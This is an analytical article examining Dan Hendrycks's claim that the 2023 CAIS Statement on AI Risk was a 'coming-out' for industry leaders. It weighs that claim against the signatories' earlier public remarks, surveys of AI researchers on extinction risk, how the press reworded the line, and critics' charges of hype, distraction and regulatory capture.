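# Dan Hendrycks's "coming-out" remark about the 2023 AI extinction statement

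## What Hendrycks said on 30 May 2023

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the Statement on AI Risk, a single 22-word sentence about the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence, on 30 May 2023. CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research, works to enlarge the field of AI safety and argues for safety standards. More than 350 researchers, executives and engineers had signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private (*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023).

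The remark is a figure of speech, but also a factual claim about what people at the top of the AI industry believed before that day and whom they had told. Other writers have since repeated it. Whether it is true depends a good deal on whose words it uses and which people Hendrycks meant, and both are less clear than the usual retelling makes them seem.

### The statement and its signatories

The *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." A preamble more than twice as long precedes it, as the German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). CAIS writes there that experts and the public already discuss many risks from AI, but that it can still be "difficult to voice concerns" about the worst of them. CAIS intended the sentence to remove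 this obstacle and to "create common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and well-known people take the worst risks seriously.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, head the list. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic follow them. CAIS has since edited the list, which now includes two co-founders of xAI, a company that Elon Musk announced only in July 2023. An early copy is therefore a better guide to the first days. *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"* (Loosley, 2023), a post to an Australian mailing list, reproduced the top of the page on 31 May. Of the fourteen people named in that copy, six were at Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and eight were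 academics.

Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed, but Meta was conspicuously absent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and was the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, did not sign. CAIS checked each signature by email or personal contact, so there is little reason to doubt that the people listed agreed to sign.

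David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, initiated the statement, as Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to Roose, a few well-known experts, including Hinton, saw the text before it reached several of the major AI labs, where some employees signed it. Hinton had left Google that same month to speak more freely about the possible harms of AI. An employee who saw the text at that later stage would be joining Hinton, which is much easier than going first. That would have been a sensible reason for the order, though Roose does not report that the organisers chose it for this reason.

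Hendrycks told several reporters that the statement was short because it had to suit people who disagreed about which dangers were most likely and what to do about them. He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, a newsletter for Fortune (Meyer, 2023), quotes him as saying that in a longer text "people might object to small details". Meyer suspected that the lack of detail also appealed to executives because it let them talk up the power of their technology without committing to anything that might limit their options later.

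The organisers had a recent example of the alternative in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, another AI nonprofit, published in March 2023. The letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Goudarzi (2023) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it. Elon Musk was among the signatories, but few people at the leading labs were. The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign and rejected a voluntary pause, and Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

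The jump in signatures from the labs between March and May is what one would expect if Hendrycks was right, but also if the second text was simply easier to sign. The March letter called on the labs to halt their main line of work, whereas the May statement made no specific demand of them. An executive who feared extinction but opposed a pause would have refused the letter and signed the statement without ever having hidden that fear.

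### One word in quotation marks

The remark takes up one sentence in Roose's article, and only the word "coming-out" is in quotation marks. The rest is Roose's paraphrase, including the statement that "some industry leaders" had expressed concerns "only in private" about the risks of the technology they were developing. The paraphrase does not mention extinction, but given the subject of the interview, it probably refers to extinction or something close to it. The words "of sorts" do not appear in the article, so anyone who quotes Hendrycks as saying "a coming-out of sorts" has added them.

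Roose paraphrased Hendrycks, but a reporter who writes that somebody "said in an interview that" something was the case vouches for the substance of the whole clause, so Hendrycks may well have used the phrase "industry leaders". However, the phrase also occurs in the article's headline, in its opening sentence and again further down, where Roose remarks on the oddity of executives who warn against their own products. Roose could have narrowed a looser comment about people in the field to fit that theme. There is no way to tell without a transcript of the interview.

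The direct quotation that follows can be checked, and it is about a different and larger set of people. Hendrycks complained of a "very common misconception, even in the A.I. community", that there were only "a handful of doomers". (At the time, "doomer" was an informal and often mocking term for someone who thinks that AI may well cause a catastrophe.) "But, in fact, many people privately would express concerns about these things," he said. The word "privately" supports part of the paraphrase, but the quotation doesn't mention leaders or companies. It also lacks the word "only", which is what makes the paraphrase a strong claim. Without that word, the people Hendrycks described may also have expressed their concerns in public.

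In a second version, published by the Associated Press on the same day, O'Brien (2023), in *Experts*, quoted Hendrycks at greater length and gave the metaphor in Hendrycks's own words. Hendrycks said CAIS had needed to get people to "come out of the closet, so to speak, on this issue", because many of them were "silently speaking among each other".

The reference to the closet settles which sense of "coming-out" Hendrycks meant. A person in the closet hides something true about himself because he expects to suffer for disclosing it, and Hendrycks was evidently claiming that the signatories had held back in the same way. The noun also has an older use, for a young woman's formal entry into society, but in that sense the remark would mean only that some executives were appearing together for a cause for the first time. It would not imply that they had concealed anything. The Associated Press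 quotation comes from a different report, but it would be odd if Hendrycks had used two such similar expressions in unrelated senses on the same subject and the same day.

The two reports differ on who had been in the closet. In O'Brien's report, the sentence just before the closet remark has Hendrycks speaking of "a variety of people from all top universities in various different fields". The next sentence begins with "So", and the "people" in it are most naturally the same academics. In Roose's report, they are executives and senior researchers at companies. Both groups are on the list, and Hendrycks may have believed the same thing of both, but evidence about one group is not evidence about the other.

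There is some evidence that academics were reluctant to raise extinction risk, though much of it comes from Krueger. He told the Canadian committee that for most of his time in the field human extinction had been "a taboo topic" and that researchers had feared for their careers if they raised it. In *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), a New Scientist comment published less than six weeks before the statement, he asked why more experts were not speaking up. One reason he gave O'Brien was that scientists do not want to look as if they are crediting AI with consciousness or "doing something magic". Krueger uses the same idiom as Hendrycks in his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*. As a student in Montreal some years earlier, he had defended the "alarmists" on his research group's mailing list, in a thread that ran to 66 replies, eleven of them from Bengio, then a sceptic. After that, Krueger writes,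 he was irrevocably "out of the closet" as a doomer, and nearly everyone he talked to about the subject openly mocked him or called him crazy.

None of this applies easily to a chief executive. Altman had no academic post to lose and no supervisor to impress. If he or Hassabis kept quiet, it was more likely because of customers, investors and regulators. Altman had not been entirely quiet either, since Roose's article mentions his warning to a Senate subcommittee earlier that month. Hinton fits the paraphrase better, as a senior figure in industry who, by Meyer's account, had held back from criticising any company while Google employed him. But he had resigned and begun to speak out before the statement appeared, so the statement was not his coming-out.

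### Why a list of names might help

Hendrycks's remark implies that a group can be wrong about its own members' views. Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where many people privately hold a view while each wrongly believes that few others do. Hendrycks did not use the term in either report, but the "misconception" he described about a handful of doomers fits the definition.

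In a hypothetical office of ten colleagues, six worry that AI could lead to extinction. The subject never comes up, and each of the ten guesses that exactly one of the other nine is worried. The correct number is five for those who worry and six for the other four. A worried colleague will raise the matter only if she expects at least three others to agree with her. She expects one, so she says nothing, and the other five stay quiet for the same reason. All ten take the silence as a sign that they guessed correctly. They are mistaken about one another's views, not about AI, and the mistake can last indefinitely without anyone lying, because it produces the silence that seems to confirm it.

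Now suppose someone asks each of the ten separately, collects six signatures and publishes them together. Signing takes less courage than speaking up, since no signatory has to stand alone. Each of the six sees five other names, more than the three she needed, so she can bring up the subject at lunch.

A confidential survey would have achieved only part of this. If a manager told each colleague separately that six of the ten were worried, all of them would have the right number, but none would know that the others had it. A worried engineer might still expect a colleague to think her a crank with one ally. Publication removes that doubt too, because everyone has seen the list, knows that the others have seen it, knows that they know this, and so on without end. This is "common knowledge" in the technical sense, which is presumably why CAIS used the phrase in the preamble.

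The mechanism depends on people being able to find the names that matter to them. One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, complained about this under the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*. New signatures had stopped appearing at least a day before the launch. The commenter was glad to have Hinton, but thought many academics would find it more useful to know who at their own institution had signed, since few of them would collaborate with Hinton. In the office example, a famous outsider's signature does not correct anyone's guess about the other nine people.

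Neither Roose nor O'Brien reports any figure from Hendrycks for how many people in the AI community were worried, or for how many others they thought were, so their reports don't show how closely the community resembled the office. Hendrycks talked to a great many researchers while gathering signatures, which put him in a good position to notice the misconception, but he also had an interest in announcing it.

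Even in the invented office, the list doesn't show how likely each signatory thinks extinction is, or why four colleagues didn't sign. One signatory may put the chance at one in a hundred and another at one in two, and both can agree that reducing it should be a priority. Another commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that the sentence does not quite amount to an admission that the probability is more than trivial. The four colleagues may be unworried, may have disliked the comparison with nuclear war, or may have been on holiday. A signature also doesn't guarantee lasting agreement. Two days after the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he should learn not to join group statements.

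The list of names does not show what the signatories had said before, which is the most important gap for assessing Hendrycks's remark. Bengio had publicly signed the pause letter in March, but the page CAIS published in May lists him just as it would list a researcher who had never mentioned the subject except to friends.

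## Whether AI leaders had kept their worries private

Hendrycks's remark is mostly wrong about the most famous industry leaders on the list. Several of them had talked publicly about AI and human extinction for years, in blog posts and interviews. The remark could still be true of less prominent executives, but neither Roose nor O'Brien reports that Hendrycks named one.

### What the best-known signatories had already said

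In 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. If a machine did wipe out humanity, he thought it would more probably do so because it had a use for the resources people live on while pursuing some unrelated goal than out of malevolence. He also wrote that surviving such a machine "may not be possible".

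In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference audience that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, relayed the line for the Future of Life Institute, along with Altman's view that President Obama should commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. The line was half a joke, but Altman was voicing his worries in public. He co-founded OpenAI later that year. In a January 2023 interview, he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that May an Associated Press report in the Star Herald noted that OpenAI had expressed existential concerns "since its inception".

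The best evidence that Altman was holding something back comes from a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, read him the sentence from his 2015 post about the greatest threat to humanity. According to the Senate's official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs" and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman replied that he expected a significant effect on jobs that was hard to predict, called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature", and said the jobs of the future would be better. He did not point out that the post never mentions jobs.

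Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who was testifying beside Altman, told Blumenthal that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, "And he never told us what his worst fear actually is." Blumenthal let Altman answer again, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways, and that the technology could go "quite wrong". He did not mention extinction in either answer. The Decoder, a news site about AI, wrote that Altman didn't really want to answer as he had before.

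So Altman was more guarded in front of senators than he had been on his blog. It is hard to call this secrecy, since he had published the sentence that Blumenthal read out. Blumenthal also mentioned that Altman had met with senators privately. If Altman was blunter in those meetings, that would fit Hendrycks's description rather well, but the transcript does not cover them. Roose reports that about a week after the hearing, Altman and two colleagues publicly proposed an international AI safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

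Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and also signed the statement, had spoken out even earlier. In a written interview published online in 2011, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. The interviewer asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. He also worried about an arms race "if large companies and/or governments start to secretly panic".

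Hassabis and Amodei had said less, or at least less bluntly. Hassabis signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017. One principle calls for planning and mitigation of "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI, which is similar to the statement he signed in 2023. Amodei's company, Anthropic, published its views on safety in March 2023 and warned that the results could be catastrophic if powerful AI systems came to pursue dangerous goals. This was a company document, not a personal admission, but Amodei was the chief executive and had not kept the subject private.

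Hinton had begun to voice his worries before his departure from Google became news on 1 May 2023. In March, while still at the company, he told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. His alarm was fairly new. He told the New York Times that he had long thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but that he no longer thought so. Also in March, Bengio, the sceptic on Krueger's old mailing list, signed the pause letter, which warned of "an out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful digital minds. Both men seem to have changed their minds late and said so soon afterwards, which would explain the timing of their warnings without any long-kept secret.

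### Executives whom the remark might fit

Executives who had no reputation for talking about extinction are more likely to have kept their worries private. The two Microsoft officers who signed were Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz. O'Brien also mentions two Google executives in charge of AI policy, probably James Manyika and Marian Croak. The list on the Center for AI Safety page also includes Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. Neither O'Brien nor Roose quotes any of the five on what they had believed before the statement or whom they had told.

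Horvitz had publicly taken the opposite position, telling the BBC in January 2015 that he did not think people would lose control of AI. He may have signed the statement in 2023 because he had changed his mind or because he thought even a small chance was worth guarding against, but neither would be a coming-out in Hendrycks's sense.

As for the other four, a lack of earlier warnings would not show that they were privately worried. An executive who never mentioned extinction may have feared it, or may have given it no thought until GPT-4 appeared. The remark fits only an executive who was worried beforehand and had told somebody. Evidence of that can come only from the executive or someone who was in the conversation, so the claim is very hard to check. Hendrycks may have been in such conversations, but he would be unlikely to give a reporter the names of people who had confided in him. Two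 or three cases would be enough to make "some industry leaders" true.

AI leaders had reasons to keep quiet. Krueger, who had often been mocked himself, told O'Brien that extinction caused by AI systems "that get out of control" was historically the most controversial risk. In 2011, Legg thought the biggest obstacle to work on the problem was cultural rather than financial, and that serious study of it would "remain fringe" until people took the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes more seriously. Both were describing researchers. Commercial interests probably gave executives a stronger reason to keep quiet than ridicule did, but neither Roose nor O'Brien quotes an executive who says so.

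### How many researchers were worried

At least part of Hendrycks's complaint that people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers" is easier to test, because AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had been asking machine learning researchers about extinction since 2016.

In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences in the field, and 738 responded, about 17% of those contacted. It asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome a 5% probability.

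The 2016 survey had already produced the same median. Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* that it was the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017. The evidence against the misconception had therefore been public for about six years when Hendrycks complained about the misconception.

AI Impacts ran the largest survey in the series, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), that October. The statement had already been published and may have influenced the answers. AI Impacts invited around 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. It asked about half of the participants how likely it was that progress in AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The 1,321 answers to this version of the question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk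 Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question.

The remaining respondents saw one of two variants. One limited the period to the next hundred years, and the median answer was also 5%. The other was about extinction through humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. This is odd, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it should be less likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, but AI Impacts assigned hundreds to each at random, so the exact numbers clearly depend a lot on the wording.

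The survey's response rate was 15%, so people worried about AI could be overrepresented. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying participants. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Grace's best argument is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

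This makes it unlikely that a few very worried researchers produced the result. But it also counts against Hendrycks's account of people worrying in silence. A researcher who can barely remember thinking about the subject, and who writes "5%" because a questionnaire asks for a number, has not been hiding a worry.

The response rate has little bearing on whether "handful" is accurate. Across the four extinction questions in the 2023 survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, a range that *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also cites. Even the lower figure comes to about a thousand researchers, and there would still be that many if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the chance was zero.

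Some participants thought the survey was misguided. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it. He complained of "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism specified, and of scenarios that left unclear what the AI could do and when. His criticism is fair if the figures are treated as forecasts, since two people who wrote 5% may have imagined quite different events. Grace, who does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, argues that even rough guesses are enough to refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk.

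### Why 5% does not make a doomer

A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance thinks it very probably won't happen. She may also think that 5% is far too high for a risk this severe and that governments should spend a great deal to reduce it. She can consistently hold both views without being a doomer.

About 68% of the respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome, as DailyAI reported.

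The median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, which shows that a minority were much more worried than the rest. Half of the answers were 5% or lower, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Ten invented answers that would produce the same median and mean are 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 45 and 80%, although other sets would also fit. In this example, only one person thinks extinction more likely than not, and one more comes close.

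"Handful" is therefore wrong if "doomers" means everyone who takes the risk seriously. If it means only people who expect a catastrophe, doomers were a minority, though in a field of many thousands that could still be a lot of people. Hendrycks mixed the two groups in one sentence. He began with "doomers" and went on to people who "would express concerns", who could include someone who puts the risk at 5%.

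Even people who work full-time on AI risk are often less gloomy than the label suggests. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

### Newer surveys

More recent surveys of researchers are hard to compare with the AI Impacts series. The 2024 round was unpublished when Grace wrote about it in October 2025. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 53% more respondents than the 2023 survey, but Grace puts its response rate at only 4% and considers its methods weaker. Grace is assessing a rival survey, but a 4% response rate leaves a lot of room for error.

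*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a much smaller survey, which asked 111 AI experts how well they knew basic AI safety ideas. Those who knew the least were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. Either way, a researcher's impression of how many colleagues are worried will depend heavily on which ones she talks to. Someone in Hendrycks's position would meet far more worried researchers than a typical engineer would.

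Before a public event at Harvard University, audience members gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to self-selection, but also to changes in the question's wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This is a stronger position than the 2023 statement, which contained no call for a slowdown, though a researcher might want one for reasons other than extinction.

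### What researchers believed about one another

All these surveys asked people for their own views, but Hendrycks claimed that people were mistaken about what others thought. One survey from before the statement did look for such mistakes. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. They asked respondents for their opinions on disputed issues and to predict how the answers would be distributed. They then compared the predictions with the actual answers and called the mismatches "false sociological beliefs".

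Of the 480 respondents, 327 belonged to the target group of recently active authors and made up about 5% of it. A year before the statement and months before ChatGPT's release, 36% of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But agreeing that a disaster is plausible is a weak commitment, and a disaster on that scale might leave many survivors.

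Michael and colleagues found that the community was often wrong about its own views. Respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, were useful and that larger models could solve real-world problems. They underestimated how many valued linguistic structure and interdisciplinary science. So a research field can misjudge its own opinions in the way Hendrycks described, even on technical questions its members discuss all the time. However, the mistakes that Michael and colleagues highlight are not about catastrophe. A direct test of Hendrycks's claim would have required asking the same researchers in early 2023 how likely they thought extinction was and how they expected their colleagues to answer.

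## How the press repeated the line and how critics answered

Other outlets began repeating Hendrycks's remark on the day Roose's article appeared. Several shortened it and tended to cut the words that had made it a strong claim. Critics objected to the statement and its signatories but did not address the remark.

### How the wording changed

The NZ Herald and the San Juan Daily Star, a newspaper in Puerto Rico, reprinted Roose's article nearly word for word. Both kept the hyphen in "coming-out", the word "some" and the phrase "but only in private". The reprints brought the remark to more readers, but they aren't further evidence that Hendrycks made it, because both depend on the same interview.

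Four other outlets reworded the line. TechYes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'* is a copy of the report by The Verge, a technology news site. The other three are Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, 9to5Mac's *AI could make humans extinct, say top experts and CEOs*, and HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, a digest of a few lines.

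| Report | Phrase | Whose coming-out | Privacy, in the same sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roose | "coming-out" | "some industry leaders" | "but only in private" |
| TechYes (The Verge) | "coming-out" | "figures in the industry worried about AI risk" | nothing |
| Popular Science | "coming out" | "some industry leaders" | nothing |
| 9to5Mac | "coming out" | "AI experts" | "privately", and afraid to speak publicly |
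| HOLO | "coming-out" | "some industry leaders" | "only expressed concerns in private" |

Omitting "some" changes the meaning, though omitting the hyphen does not. Without "some", The Verge's version could cover every worried person in the industry, including Altman, whose worries had been in print since 2015. Popular Science kept "some" but dropped "only in private", which made the claim easier to defend. Both outlets later quote Hendrycks's line about people who "privately would express concerns", so their readers learned that there had been some secrecy, but not that these leaders had supposedly never spoken in public.

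9to5Mac doesn't name Hendrycks as the speaker, and it says the experts had kept quiet "for fear of ridicule", a motive that is not in Roose's article. That guess is reasonable for academics, since Krueger told the Associated Press that people used to mock him for his concerns, but less so for chief executives. 9to5Mac also changed "industry leaders" to "AI experts", which made the motive seem more plausible.

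HOLO kept nearly all of Roose's wording but put it in the wrong place. Hendrycks had made two separate points to Roose, one about why the statement was short and one about who had signed it. HOLO put the "coming-out" between dashes in a sentence about the statement's brevity, which was meant to unite experts who disagreed on specifics. A hurried reader could think "coming-out" referred to the brevity.

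The New York Times also published the article in Spanish, on 31 May. Sánchez (2023), in *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'*, a summary for the National Autonomous University of Mexico, calls the letter the "salida a la luz" ("coming to light") of the fears of many people inside the industry. Sánchez doesn't use "salir del clóset", the Spanish idiom for coming out of the closet. In this version the fears emerge, and nobody in particular has been hiding them. The wording also changes from "some" industry leaders to "many" people in the industry. Since this is a summary, the changes may be Sánchez's rather than the newspaper translator's.

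Outlets that took the Associated Press story printed the closet quotation instead. In Cheddar's version, for example, Hendrycks speaks of people at top universities who had to "come out of the closet", whereas the Times version was about executives. None of the outlets above printed both versions, so someone who read only one of them could not tell that the two versions described different groups coming out.

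Vincent's report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, may or may not have taken its wording from the Times. He wrote that CAIS had convinced "major industry players to come out publicly with their concerns", without putting the phrase in quotation marks or crediting the Times. He had exchanged emails with Hendrycks himself, and "come out publicly" is ordinary English, so he could easily have arrived at it on his own.

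Several outlets quoted Hendrycks without the remark. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) quoted the line about 30 potential interventions from Roose's article. The Washington Post, in a story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), quoted an email in which he called for "widespread acknowledgment of the stakes" before any useful discussion of policy. This is close to the idea behind the remark, but he didn't say in the email that anyone had been hiding anything. Hendrycks may have used the stronger image only in conversation.

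IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (5 June 2023) comes nearer than any critic to contradicting the remark. It notes that many of the signatories had "previously expressed concerns" about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines as capable as humans at most tasks. It also quotes Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who called the statement "without precedent" and asked when anyone had ever heard technology entrepreneurs tell the public that their work could wipe out the human race. Shane Legg had done so in 2011. The statement in May 2023 was new because three chief executives signed the same sentence on the same day.

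### Hype and marketing

None of the critics quoted in this coverage addresses the phrase "coming-out" or disputes that some executives had worried in private. Popular Science can give the opposite impression because it prints the remark and then turns to critics. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which promotes ethical AI development, called the warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote in an essay that the signatories were essentially saying "hold me back!", which he called "just a form of bluffing". Both were talking about the statement, not Hendrycks's remark. Rushkoff was kinder in an email to the magazine: "They mean well. Most of them." People who mean well are not usually bluffing, so it is hard to tell whether Rushkoff thought the fear was real.

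The charge that warnings about AI serve commercial interests predates the statement. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was useful marketing for a chief executive like Altman. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) repeated the line on the day of the statement's release. Sceptics in the Washington Post's story similarly said that companies selling AI tools benefit if people think the tools are more powerful than they are.

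The extinction warning could work as advertising, though defenders of the signatories found that idea absurd because no sensible company advertises that its product could kill everyone. According to Cheddar, Hendrycks told the Associated Press that nobody was worried in this way about GPT-4 or ChatGPT as they then were. The danger lay in some later product. A customer who hears this learns that today's chatbot is safe to buy and that its maker is on the way to something immensely powerful.

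The better reply is that marketing can't fully explain why Altman or most of the academics signed the statement. Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity before OpenAI existed, and most of the academics weren't selling a chatbot.

The charge that talk of extinction is good for business doesn't contradict the claim that the leaders were worried, since people can profit from talking about a danger they truly fear. But it does cast doubt on the words "only in private". If the charge is right, executives had a reason to talk about extinction and little reason to keep quiet. Both claims could still hold if such talk sounded cranky before ChatGPT and impressive afterwards. The same executive might then have hidden the worry in 2021 and advertised it in 2023, but the market would explain that change at least as much as courage would.

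### Distraction from present harms

Baker also objected that talk of hypothetical risks distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today", such as exploited labour and stolen data. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, made the same point in a tweet. She wrote that when "the AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'" to distract everyone from their practices, "we should make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask". Goudarzi cited the tweet in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Columbia Journalism Review quoted it a week later. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, whom Google had pushed out in 2019, made the same complaint in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* in Fast Company Middle East.

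Hendrycks had anticipated the criticism in a Twitter thread that NPR (2023) quoted. He listed bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and other urgent risks, and wrote that managing them alongside the larger ones was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". He thought it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. He told the Associated Press that nuclear scientists in the 1930s had been right to urge caution before anyone had built a bomb.

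This is hard to dispute as a point about what societies can do, and some of the critics didn't dispute it. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day as the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wanted extreme future risks to be part of the conversation but not to dominate it. They disagreed with Hendrycks about the order of priorities because they thought present harms were more urgent. They asked why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of handling the AI it already had.

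Whittaker's complaint was about what the companies wanted, which "yes/and" doesn't address. Fast Company Middle East points out that Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system, yet had threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if it "overregulated" AI. The EU's law was close to passing, while a licence for future systems was a long way off. One would expect this if the companies preferred to discuss distant rules, though a company can also dislike a particular law for ordinary reasons.

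All of this is compatible with the remark, because a sincere warning can distract people just as a cynical one can. If anything, someone who really believes that AI might kill everyone is more likely to talk over a colleague who wants to discuss biased hiring software.

### Regulation, and why the signatories did not stop

The third charge was regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to benefit themselves. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, complained on Twitter that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times added that social media companies had similarly asked for regulation and then gained a say when governments wrote the laws. The newspaper asked CAIS about its funding and received no immediate reply.

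Lazar and colleagues made the argument without suggesting a plot. They wrote that the greatest risks from a technology have come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power, and that the industry leaders who signed the statement were "precisely the people best positioned to do just that". They advised readers to be wary of people who want both to profit from bringing fire and to "be trusted as the firefighters".

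The statement doesn't mention regulation, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who had also signed it, pointed out with some sarcasm in his weekly AI newsletter, *AI #14* (2023). One critic he quoted claimed that the chief executives and others owned large parts of the leading AI companies and had sided with the worriers out of self-interest. Mowshowitz called this "Blatantly untrue" but gave no figures. He did see a danger of self-interest in Microsoft's recent proposal that a new agency license powerful AI at three levels: applications, trained models and data centres. He thought this plan looked more like an attempt to shut out competitors than Altman's did.

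Several critics asked why the signatories who were building AI didn't stop. Lazar and colleagues wrote that if industry leaders believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should "immediately shut down their data centres" and hand everything over to national governments. Whittaker told Fast Company Middle East that she would know the warning wasn't "just theater" when they quit their jobs and unplugged the data centres. Hinton did resign from Google that month. Sánchez wondered whether greed kept the others developing AI.

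Defenders replied that one company cannot solve the problem by leaving the race, because a less careful one would take its place. Suppose an executive believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% if her company keeps going and 12% if it drops out and a reckless rival moves up. She should then keep going, however frightened she is. Only an agreement that binds everyone would let her stop safely. Some defenders therefore compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting, although both would be better off if neither did.

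The argument is sound, but it excuses only a refusal to stop alone. In March the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had also turned down a pause for all the labs at once, though they may have doubted that everyone would comply. An executive who was not frightened and wanted to keep her job would make the same argument, so it can't help anyone tell whether an executive is frightened.

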